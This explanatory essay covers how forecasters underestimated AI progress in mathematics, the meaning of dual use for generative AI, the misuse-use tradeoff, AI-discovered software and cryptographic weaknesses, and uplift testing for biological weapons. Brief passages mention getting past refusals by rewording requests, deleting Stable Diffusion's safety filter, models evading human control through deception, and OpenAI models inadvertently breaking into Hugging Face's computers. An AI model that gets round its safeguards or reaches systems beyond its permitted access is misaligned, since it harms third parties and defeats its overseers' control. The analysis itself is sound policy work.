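The largest recent misjudgement concerned mathematics. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of its survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* recounts that the 352 participants in 2016 estimated, among other things, when AI would fold laundry, write school essays and beat people at Angry Birds.

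The 2024 round, held in December, had more than 1,000 respondents who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving an open problem on a par with a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Mathematicians had solved one by the time of the survey.

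Twenty-one months later, AI solved another problem. OpenAI's system proved that a smooth flow can break down under the equations that describe how fluids move, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. In the solution, a vortex spirals inward and its core shrinks as it spins faster, until the equations break down after a finite time. OpenAI published the proof on September 8 in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It also published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step.

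A week earlier, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had set an unreleased model to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems. Up to 10,000 agents worked at once, for about 88 hours in all, and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that the proof covers the versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid, while most people have in mind the versions without one. The Clay Institute nevertheless said three days later that the problem "has apparently been settled". There is also a dispute about credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using AI tools from both Anthropic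 and OpenAI. He says OpenAI began only after hearing of their work. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before its release, but concedes that its models may have benefited from anonymised records of the pair's sessions. Either way, AI agents produced a proof decades before most researchers expected one.

On November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on the same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and its Lean version was 17 million lines long.

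The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Mathematicians will need much longer to understand the proof, since written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

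The two proofs needed very different amounts of human help. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results in October and got most of them from a single prompt.

Famous successes can still give too rosy a picture of what AI does with a typical open problem. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) counts 49 open problems posed under the name of the FrontierMath benchmark. By the autumn, AI had solved five alone and people working with AI had solved another five:

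| Importance | Posed | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

*Calabi-Yau at 50* also claims that AI can solve a generic, well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. That may be fair for research-level test questions with known answers. On these open problems the rate was 20%, counting those solved with human help. Still, hardly anyone would have forecast even 20% two years earlier.

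### What other forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which collects forecasts every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's 339 experts gave a median chance of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or above and a quarter put it at 30% or below, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

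These forecasts were much better than the researchers' median of 2054, but they still implied that a solution in 2026 was unlikely. If the chance were the same every year, a 60% chance over fifteen years would be about 6% a year, an 81% chance about 10%, and a 30% chance about 2%. So a solution by September 2026 would have surprised both the panel's optimists and its pessimists, even though their forecasts for 2040 differed widely. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

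Todd's review compares his own and other people's forecasts with 18 months of progress. The clearest miss was on FrontierMath. He forecast a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Bengio and colleagues cite another forecast from the Institute, in which experts gave even odds that AI would reach 75% on the benchmark's undergraduate-level problems by 2030.

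Other forecasts in the review were also too low, by very different amounts:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
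| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Three of Todd's five formal forecasts had outcomes within his stated intervals, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He scored the forecasts himself a few weeks after an extraordinary run of results in mathematics, when a review was likely to find large underestimates. But the panel's published forecasts show the same pattern.

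LEAP's experts predicted in late 2025 that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for the end of 2030. One reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved at most one each, but three different problems between them. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but on a test that small, each extra solution adds almost seven points.

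### Why so many forecasts were too low

In early 2025 forecasters could not tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last. Todd writes that he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, in case progress reverted to the mean. Suppose capability had been growing by one unit a year and then began growing by two. A forecaster who thinks the two rates equally likely will reasonably predict growth of 1.5, which will be 25% too low if the faster rate continues. One such miss doesn't indicate bad judgement, but repeated misses are more worrying. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and LEAP's experts underestimated it again in the survey that began two months later.

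Relying on base rates caused a similar problem. LEAP panellists with low forecasts for the Millennium problems pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of anyone solving another by 2040 would be about 45%, so an expert who gave AI 30% was not being careless. But the base rate was a reasonable guide only as long as human mathematicians did the work, and it gave no information about what thousands of AI agents could do by working on every problem at once.

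Todd also thinks he misread how benchmark scores grow. He now sees a rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to one from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. The S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used to combine benchmarks nearly matches this, since the improvement that takes a model from 2% to 4% on one test would take it from 10% to about 18% on an easier one. Someone who thinks in percentage points will see almost no progress until scores rise sharply.

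This mistake explains only part of the error in the FrontierMath forecast. The best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 40% at the end of the year, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same problems. Extending that rise to September 2026 gives roughly 56% along a straight line and roughly 60% along the S-shaped curve. The actual score was 94%. Using the right curve would have helped a little, but progress also sped up, and Todd admits he gave that possibility too little weight.

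Weak incentives probably mattered less. Astral Codex Ten notes that participants have little reason to work hard on very low probabilities, because small differences have almost no effect on their reward or reputation. Under the Brier score, if an event does not happen, a forecast of 0.4% scores 0.00002 and a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009. This is a good reason to treat the tournament's extinction estimates as rough, but it does not explain the benchmark forecasts well, because those came due within a few years and had probabilities large enough to affect a score. Carelessness should also produce errors in both directions, and nearly all of these errors went one way.

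The choice of questions had a larger effect. Forecasting tournaments need outcomes that everyone can agree on, so their AI questions tend to be about benchmarks, especially in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and AI has improved fastest. The same forecasters might well have looked too optimistic in a tournament about robots doing housework.

Small changes in a question's wording can move forecasts by decades. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their median was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view of either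 date, and the 2054 estimate for mathematics deserves the same caution.

Readers can misunderstand a question too. LEAP asked its experts what share of the panel would later say that the world in 2030 most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's report first presented this as the probability of the rapid scenario, and the Institute corrected it after a critic pointed out the difference. An expert nearly certain that rapid progress would not happen might still expect a quarter of the panel to say it had.

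Whether a forecast counts as right also depends on the question's exact wording, so a forecaster can be right about AI's abilities and wrong on the question, or the reverse. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, drew a median forecast of December 2035 from 17 people. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. The Riemann proof would fail the first condition because Alpöge guided the work, though it easily meets LEAP's standard of substantial help. The Navier–Stokes proof has a better claim to independence, but a journal still has to publish it.

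### Forecasts that were right or too high

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total employment and economic output by now, and they were right. Todd also wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. But a forecast can be correct even if its assumptions about AI were wrong. For example, someone might have expected small economic effects because they thought AI would still be bad at mathematics in 2026. AI became very good at mathematics and the effects have still been small, so that person's success so far is poor evidence that they will be right about the economy in 2030.

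Forecasters have also done well on investment. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a long forecast, known as Bio Anchors, of when developers could afford enough computing power to train human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that her estimates of company spending and the price of computing power were close, so she more or less predicted the huge build-out of data centres. She did not account for training runs getting longer. Because she had published each part of the forecast separately, critics could tell which parts were accurate.

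Some benchmark forecasts were too high. At the start of 2025, AI Digest surveyed people on how much AI would progress that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the survey helps track something like the view behind the AI 2027 scenario. One participant who later checked their answers had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and had greatly underestimated revenue. People who already expect fast progress can overshoot, so simply raising every forecast would be the wrong way to correct for the recent record.

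The same forecaster can be too cautious about one ability and too hopeful about another. *Hurtling through 2026* set out a range of things AI might do that year. The low end was solving the hardest problem of the mathematical olympiad, and in July several AI systems went further with perfect scores. The high end was making a text adventure from a one-paragraph prompt, with ten hours of play as good as one of the author's favourites. The author judged that AI had clearly not done this. These results fit the divide between checkable and open-ended work, since an olympiad answer can be marked but the quality of a game is a matter of taste.

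The boldest public predictions have a poor record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of them and had settled five by September. Only the prediction that AI would win olympiad gold in 2025 came true. Of the four that failed, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei that it would be writing 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site looks for the loudest claims, so one success in five is weak evidence of how reliable these people are in general.

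Company leaders did better in Todd's review, and most were only slightly too optimistic. He also found that the AI 2027 scenario, which many readers considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy" when Schmidt predicted it in July 2025.

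Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to eighteen. This correction may be useful for short-range claims about products and benchmarks, but allowing up to three times the stated period becomes very generous for longer-range claims. Hinton made his prediction about radiologists in 2016 and gave it five years, so the same rule would give him until 2031.

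## What dual use means for generative AI

Even someone who knew in 2024 that AI would soon prove famous theorems could not have predicted whether that ability would do more good or harm, because that depends on how people choose to use it. People could use the same mathematical skill to settle the Riemann hypothesis or to find weaknesses in encryption.

### The older sense and the wider one

"Dual use" first described things with both civil and military uses, such as a machine tool that may cut parts for missiles as well as cars. Governments still use the term this way in export controls, for goods, software and know-how that companies may need a licence to sell abroad.

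In the 2000s, biologists began to use the term "dual use" for research that could either help or hurt people. A study of how a flu virus spreads can help scientists design vaccines, but it can also help someone who wants to start an epidemic. Discussions of AI mostly use this wider sense, which covers knowledge or technology that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

The two senses often cover different uses. A fraudster with a chatbot does harm without any military purpose, while an army that uses one to translate repair manuals may harm nobody. The wider sense also depends on what counts as harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call misuse a contentious and political concept, and keep to cases that large parts of society would see as harmful. Their example is American limits on exports of AI chips to China, which aimed partly to hinder domestic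 surveillance, though the Chinese government presumably doesn't consider that surveillance a misuse.

For just under fifteen months, the United States also had an official definition of dual use for AI. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". Developers train a foundation model on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) quotes the order's definition in full. To qualify as dual-use, a model needed at least tens of billions of parameters and had to be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically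 finding and exploiting software flaws in many targets, and evading human control through deception.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the definition lost its legal force. The term survives in research and guidance, but a model's size was always a rough test of its danger. In its voluntary draft guidance, the institute acknowledged that people can also misuse many smaller, specialised models. The order also made developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, a threshold that is likewise based on size.

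### Accidents, side effects and misbehaving systems

Dual use concerns what people deliberately do with a technology. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. The order's last example, evading human control, does not really belong under dual use, because a model might do that without anyone wanting it to.

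If a nurse asks a chatbot for a dose and it gives the wrong figure, the harm is an accident. If a data centre pushes up local electricity prices, that is a side effect that would happen even if every user meant well. A system can also misbehave on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes this as an inadvertent hack.

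These harms need different remedies. Checking customers' identities may stop a criminal, but it won't stop a model that attacks a company without instructions. Making answers more accurate prevents accidents, but it also makes the model more useful to the criminal. Still, different harms can depend on the same ability. A model that couldn't break into computers could not have helped a thief or attacked Hugging Face by itself, so one new capability can raise both risks.

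### Why generative models are dual use by construction

Many generative systems produce candidates and keep the one that scores highest under a chosen rule. The rule can reward anything that someone can express as a number or a preference, so changing the rule makes the same system search for something else.

Suppose a model reads a large program and ranks its parts by how likely each is to contain a security flaw. The ranking is equally useful to a maintainer deciding what to repair first and an attacker deciding where to look for a way in, because its accuracy doesn't depend on who reads it.

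Avoiding harm can require detailed knowledge of it. Drug designers use models that predict toxicity so they can avoid molecules that would poison patients. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published an experiment in which they had such a model search for toxic molecules instead. According to Anderljung and Hazell, it listed more than 40,000 within hours and predicted that some would be more lethal than known chemical weapons. The researchers had built the model with public data and software.

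All 40,000 were predictions, and the researchers made none of the molecules. A model of toxicity can be wrong, especially about molecules unlike the ones it was trained on. Turning a prediction into a weapon also takes ingredients, equipment and skill, and treaties and export laws already restrict many of the ingredients. But the experiment did show that the model had been harmless because of the goal it was given, not because it lacked information, so anyone who controlled the goal could make it harmful. The model was also small enough to run on a laptop, so one of the clearest known examples of dual use in AI would not have met the executive order's definition.

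The user of a language model supplies the goal in a request. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that these models often comply if someone rewords the request or adds text to it. Safeguards are even weaker when anyone can download the model. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could turn off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

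Developers can make a model less dual use by keeping a harmful ability out of it from the start. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data of DALL-E 2, another image generator, which did little to limit its use for ordinary pictures. This works when the harmful ability is separate from the useful ones. It would not work for software security, because a model has to recognise flaws to repair them, and attackers can use that same ability.

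### Is everything dual use?

Kitchen knives, electricity and chemistry textbooks can all serve good and bad ends, and so can almost any useful ability. Simply classifying something as dual use or not is therefore uninformative. But abilities differ greatly in how specific their help is, how far that help is from harm, and whether anyone can reverse the harm.

A model that can diagnose why an attacker's last attempt failed gives him much more specific help than a chemistry textbook, which serves thousands of purposes and contains nothing about his plan. The most extreme cases are tools with hardly any good use, such as DeepNude, an application that turned ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Anderljung and Hazell think some capabilities of this sort should not exist.

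Distance from harm matters because serious attacks usually take several steps, and AI may help with only some of them. If an attacker must complete five steps and has a 50% chance at each, he succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that makes one step certain raises his chance to about 6%, and one that makes four steps certain raises it to 50%. But if the fifth step is obtaining a tightly controlled material, and he has a 1% chance of getting it, perfect help with the other four still leaves his overall chance at 1%. The institute's draft notes that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk far more than the model does. It also considers only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what exists without it.

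Society gets more chances to improve its defenses when a harm can be reversed. A bank can refund a fraud victim and improve its checks before the next fraud, but nobody can recall a virus after it has spread or make a published secret private again.

These differences separate cases that the label "dual use" groups together. Correcting someone's spelling is general help, far from harm and easy to undo. A list of predicted toxins is specific and concerns irreversible harm, but using it to hurt anyone would still take several hard steps. A practical method for breaking widely used encryption would be specific and irreversible, and an attacker who already had the encrypted messages would have little left to do to read them.

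### Preventing misuse without losing good uses

Almost anything that hinders misuse also hinders good uses, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. In their example, a criminal might ask about the most effective ways to hack a particular network, but so might the person whose job is to protect it.

They suggest comparing two ratios, whose product can be written as

harm prevented / value lost = (M/U × d/v) × (p/q × e/f)

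There are M misuses, which do average harm d, and U good uses, which have average value v. A measure catches a share p of the misuses and, by mistake, a share q of the good uses. It reduces the harm of the misuses it catches by a proportion e, and the value of the good uses it catches by a proportion f. The first bracket, called the value ratio, describes the technology, and the second, called the targetedness ratio, describes the measure. If their product is above 1, the harm the measure prevents exceeds the value it destroys.

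Suppose a model receives a million good requests worth $10 each and 100 malicious ones that each cause $50,000 of harm. The model does $10 million of good and $5 million of harm, so the value ratio is 0.5. A filter that blocks 80% of the malicious requests and 2% of the good ones prevents $4 million of harm and costs users $200,000. The value ratio times the ratio of the two blocking rates (40) is 20, so the filter is clearly worth having, although 20,000 of the 20,080 requests it blocks are good.

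Now suppose criminals learn to reword their requests. The company makes the filter stricter, but it still stops only 5% of the malicious requests, and it also stops 10% of the good ones. The filter prevents $250,000 of harm at a cost of $1 million, and the product falls to 0.25.

The formula leaves out the cost of running the filter and any privacy loss, which Anderljung and Hazell count separately. A worse problem is that nobody knows M or d for the gravest misuses. A one-in-100-billion chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe is an expected loss of $10, which would cancel the whole value of a good request in the example. No test can distinguish that chance from one ten times larger or smaller. The formula is therefore most useful for common harms such as fraud, where companies can count cases, and least useful for the disasters that worry people most.

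Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act late, by limiting the damage from misuse or punishing it, because by then people know more about what a user has done. They favour restricting the capability itself when later measures are inadequate, the potential harm is great and the restriction can be targeted.

Scam emails meet few of these conditions. A personalised scam looks much like a marketing message, so a model that refused to write one would also refuse a lot of ordinary work. Later defences, such as spam filters, are also good. One study estimated that people would receive 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in filters.

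Chemical weapons are different, because there are countless places to attack and little time to limit the damage. Anderljung and Hazell would let people use drug-design models only through a controlled service that blocks highly toxic results, with an approval process for researchers who need those results to develop countermeasures. They think checks by companies that make chemicals to order on what their customers are buying are probably even more important.

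### The offence-defence balance

Dual use means attackers and defenders can both gain from a technology. The offence-defence balance describes which of them gains more. It depends heavily on how quickly defenders can repair a weakness, what an attack costs, and who gets access to the technology first.

A simple model of the race shows how repair and access interact. Suppose defenders get a new AI model L days before attackers do. They need f days to find a flaw with it and r days to repair the flaw. Attackers need a days to find and exploit the same flaw once they have the model. The flaw is open to attack for

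f + r − (L + a) days

and for no time at all if the result is zero or less. With a head start of 30 days, five days to find the flaw, 20 to repair it and three for the attack, the result is −8, so the repair is complete eight days before an attack is possible. If the repair takes 90 days instead, attackers have 62 days.

Better models shorten f and a for everyone, but they shorten r less because it often depends on testing, staff and maintenance schedules. As f and a approach zero, the period of danger approaches r − L, so the head start has to last as long as the repair. A few weeks may be enough for a web browser that updates itself, but equipment that an engineer has to visit may need years.

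When attacks become cheaper, more people are worth attacking. When a person had to spend several minutes writing each scam email, only wealthy or careless targets were worth the effort. In 2023, according to Anderljung and Hazell, OpenAI charged $0.002 for 750 words from one of its models, so a million scam emails of 150 words each would have cost $400 to generate. A gang that took $1,000 from each victim would have made a profit even if only one person in a million fell for it.

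In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that AI was making sophisticated cyberattacks cheaper and easier. The signatories said organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of them sell security products and some sell the models that create the danger, so they are not neutral about its urgency. But the AI developers issued the warning even though they also had commercial reasons to play down the risk from their own models.

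Developers can control early access more directly than anything else that affects the balance between help and harm. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities in that field at first. The testers' head start lasts until a rival releases an equally good model or someone steals Astra.

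### Software flaws

Software flaws are the more hopeful case. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (July 2026), Anthropic recalls that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Someone who finds such a flaw can report it privately to the program's maintainers, who fix the code and release an update. Attackers then can't use the flaw against any machine that has installed the update.

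Repairs to code accumulate, and Anderljung and Hazell note that if flawless code is possible, enough effort could eventually make a defender invulnerable. In practice, programmers keep adding code with new flaws, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

Suppose a program has 200 flaws and its maintainers repair 95% of them, leaving ten. An attacker with a 20% chance of finding each remaining flaw has an 89% chance of finding at least one. If the maintainers repair 99%, two flaws remain and the attacker's chance falls to 36%. The last few repairs therefore protect users much more than the earlier ones.

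This calculation assumes that the attacker's search is independent of the maintainers'. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and maintainers who run it first will have fixed most of the flaws the attacker could find. That is a strong reason to give defenders early access. Early access protects less against an attacker who has a different model or much more computing power.

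A repair also protects only the people who install it. Once an update is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, so those who delay are in more danger than before. AI can speed up this work for attackers just as it speeds up the repair. The open letter singled out hospitals and water treatment plants, which often can't shut down equipment for an update whenever they like. AI probably favours the defender when software has automatic updates and a capable team behind it, but much of the world's software has neither.

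### Weaknesses in cryptography

Correcting the code fixes a programming mistake. But if the weakness is in the mathematics of an encryption scheme, every correct implementation has it, so programmers have to replace the scheme everywhere.

The cryptography that lets strangers communicate securely over the internet relies on problems that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. A computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time. RSA, one of the most widely used schemes, depends on this. Nobody has proved that a fast method cannot exist. The evidence is that capable people have searched for decades without finding one. AI that is very good at mathematics casts doubt on limits that rest only on this kind of evidence.

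In July, researchers at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a program. They also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most common cipher for scrambling data with a shared key. AES mixes the data in repeated rounds, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Neither result affected any system in use.

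VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that over the same months, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told America's National Security Agency (NSA) that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On December 2 the NSA and two other agencies made the disclosures public. The agencies said in a statement that the discoveries affected some systems in current use but did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in *Feds*, Matishak and Martin, 2026).

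In the joint statement that followed on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government about what to disclose and when. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They said they test their models for this ability before release because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

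To protect against quantum computers, defenders need to move to post-quantum schemes, which cryptographers designed to resist them. An organisation first has to find every place where it uses the old schemes, then replace certificates, software and sometimes hardware. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) quotes the head of Artemis, a security company, who says that 95% of the certificates it sees among its customers use a common form of RSA and none are post-quantum. Many devices check their own software with cryptography that the manufacturer built in. The NSA warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

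For secret messages, even a prompt replacement may come too late. Adversaries already collect encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca expresses the problem. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the years it takes to replace the old scheme, and z the years until an attacker can break it. If

x + y > z

some of the data will become readable too soon. Suppose a hospital must keep records private for 20 years, needs three years to change its systems, and faces attackers who are ten years away from a working method. A record that someone intercepts today becomes readable ten years too early, and one intercepted just before the change becomes readable 13 years too early. No later upgrade can protect either of them. A login code that expires in a minute has an x close to zero, so the hospital has to worry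 only about finishing the change in time.

Signatures are less of a problem in this respect. A forged signature does harm only while people still trust its scheme, so replacing the scheme in time prevents all harm, except on devices whose cryptography nobody can change.

Keenan Skelly, who runs the security company Divergent Labs, doesn't think the danger has grown much. She points out in gHale's article that nobody has broken RSA and that the NSA had already recommended the same replacement schemes. In her view, only the schedule is new. That is a fair reading of the official advice, but the schedule matters most in Mosca's rule. If z falls from ten years to four, a company that planned to take eight years will be exposed even if its data needs to stay secret for only a day.

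### Whether to slow the research

The government's response went beyond advice, but accounts of it conflict. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, but that it was unclear whether all of them did. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused it. According to the same report, new rules could require security clearances for such research and give the NSA a first look at the findings. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). These accounts could all be true if the request was informal and covered only a narrow line of work, but nobody outside the talks can confirm that.

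One reason for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei writes that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Research meant to warn defenders also produces something worth stealing, and the companies largely oversee their own security.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution in publishing discoveries but argues against slowing discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust a cryptographic scheme because it has withstood serious attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. She also thinks nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that a pause by legitimate researchers would not stop adversaries from making the same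 discovery.

Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and any restrictions would apply to the AI companies that cite her. But Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that independent experts have also said controls on this research would harm national security, so self-interest can't explain all of the opposition.

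Her argument is strongest if others will soon find the same weaknesses anyway. Two companies found weaknesses separately, within months, which suggests that a good enough model makes such discoveries fairly likely. Both companies are at the frontier, though, and a rival without comparable models might need another year or two. During that time, a stolen result would help it considerably. A pause would not remove this danger entirely, because someone who stole the model could repeat the search.

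The value of further research also depends on which schemes it attacks. Defenders already know that they must abandon the old ones, so they would learn little from a more efficient attack on those beyond which systems to replace first, while a thief could gain a great deal from it. Research on the new schemes is much more valuable to defenders, who are about to spend years moving everything onto them.

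Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was still choosing replacements. Researchers found HAWK's weakness, for example, before anyone depended on it. Green thought this would not hold if AI went on to undermine all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. On November 30 Anthropic also published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some leading post-quantum schemes. The results include a new attack on certain structured lattices. Goldwasser judges that the attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size to threaten any system in use, and that the research does not weaken schemes built on unstructured lattices.

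A restriction only on developing practical attacks against the old schemes would therefore score far better on Anderljung and Hazell's targetedness ratio than a halt to all AI research on cryptography. But a technique for one kind of scheme may carry over to another, and researchers often can't tell in advance which kind a technique will work against. Giving the NSA a first look would also be dual use, because the agency both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. It could use an early warning to speed up repairs, or keep a weakness secret in order to exploit it.

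## How the potential for harm is measured

A developer has to judge how much harm people could do with a new model before anyone has tried. The assessment usually has six steps. Assessors describe who might do harm and how, test the model by itself, and then test people who use it. They compare the results with what those people could do without the model, account for the effect of safeguards, and decide whether the remaining risk crosses a threshold.

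Biology is a good example because researchers have run trials with people both at computers and in a real laboratory, and the results look very different. But the steps are easier to follow if we start with a simpler crime.

### Uplift and marginal risk

A threat model describes who might do harm, what they want, what they would have to do and which parts they would find hard. Suppose a gang poses as a bank to trick people into sending money. If it makes 100 attempts a month and 2% succeed, it has two victims a month.

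Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the means they already had. If a chatbot helps the gang write more convincing messages, its success rate might rise to 3%, or 1.5 times what it was. If the chatbot also saves enough time for the gang to make 150 attempts a month, it gets 4.5 victims in an average month, 2.25 times as many as before. An assessor who looked only at the success rate would miss much of that change. If the average victim also loses $1,500 instead of $1,000, the monthly loss rises from $2,000 to $6,750, almost 3.4 times as much.

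The marginal risk, or the harm the chatbot adds, depends on what the gang had before. If it had no AI, the chatbot adds 2.5 victims a month. If it could already download an older model and use it to make 130 attempts a month at a success rate of 2.5%, it would already have 3.25 victims, and the new chatbot would add only 1.25. The developer could truthfully report that the chatbot more than doubles fraud or that it raises fraud by 38%, depending on the comparison.

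Safeguards reduce the figure again. If filters block the chatbot's extra help to the gang four times out of five, the number of additional victims falls from 1.25 to 0.25. The developer then has to decide whether that is acceptable.

Nobody can count deliberate epidemics as banks count frauds, so assessors have to test parts of the process and infer the rest.

### Threat models for biological weapons

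Anthropic uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons, which it describes in its system cards, the reports it publishes on the abilities and risks of each new model. Under the definitions in the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the world-leading specialist that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

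These definitions determine whom to test. Trials with novices are relevant to CB-1, and trials with trained biologists are more relevant to CB-2. The two kinds of trial can give different results, since a model that makes subtle mistakes might save an expert a lot of time but seriously mislead a novice.

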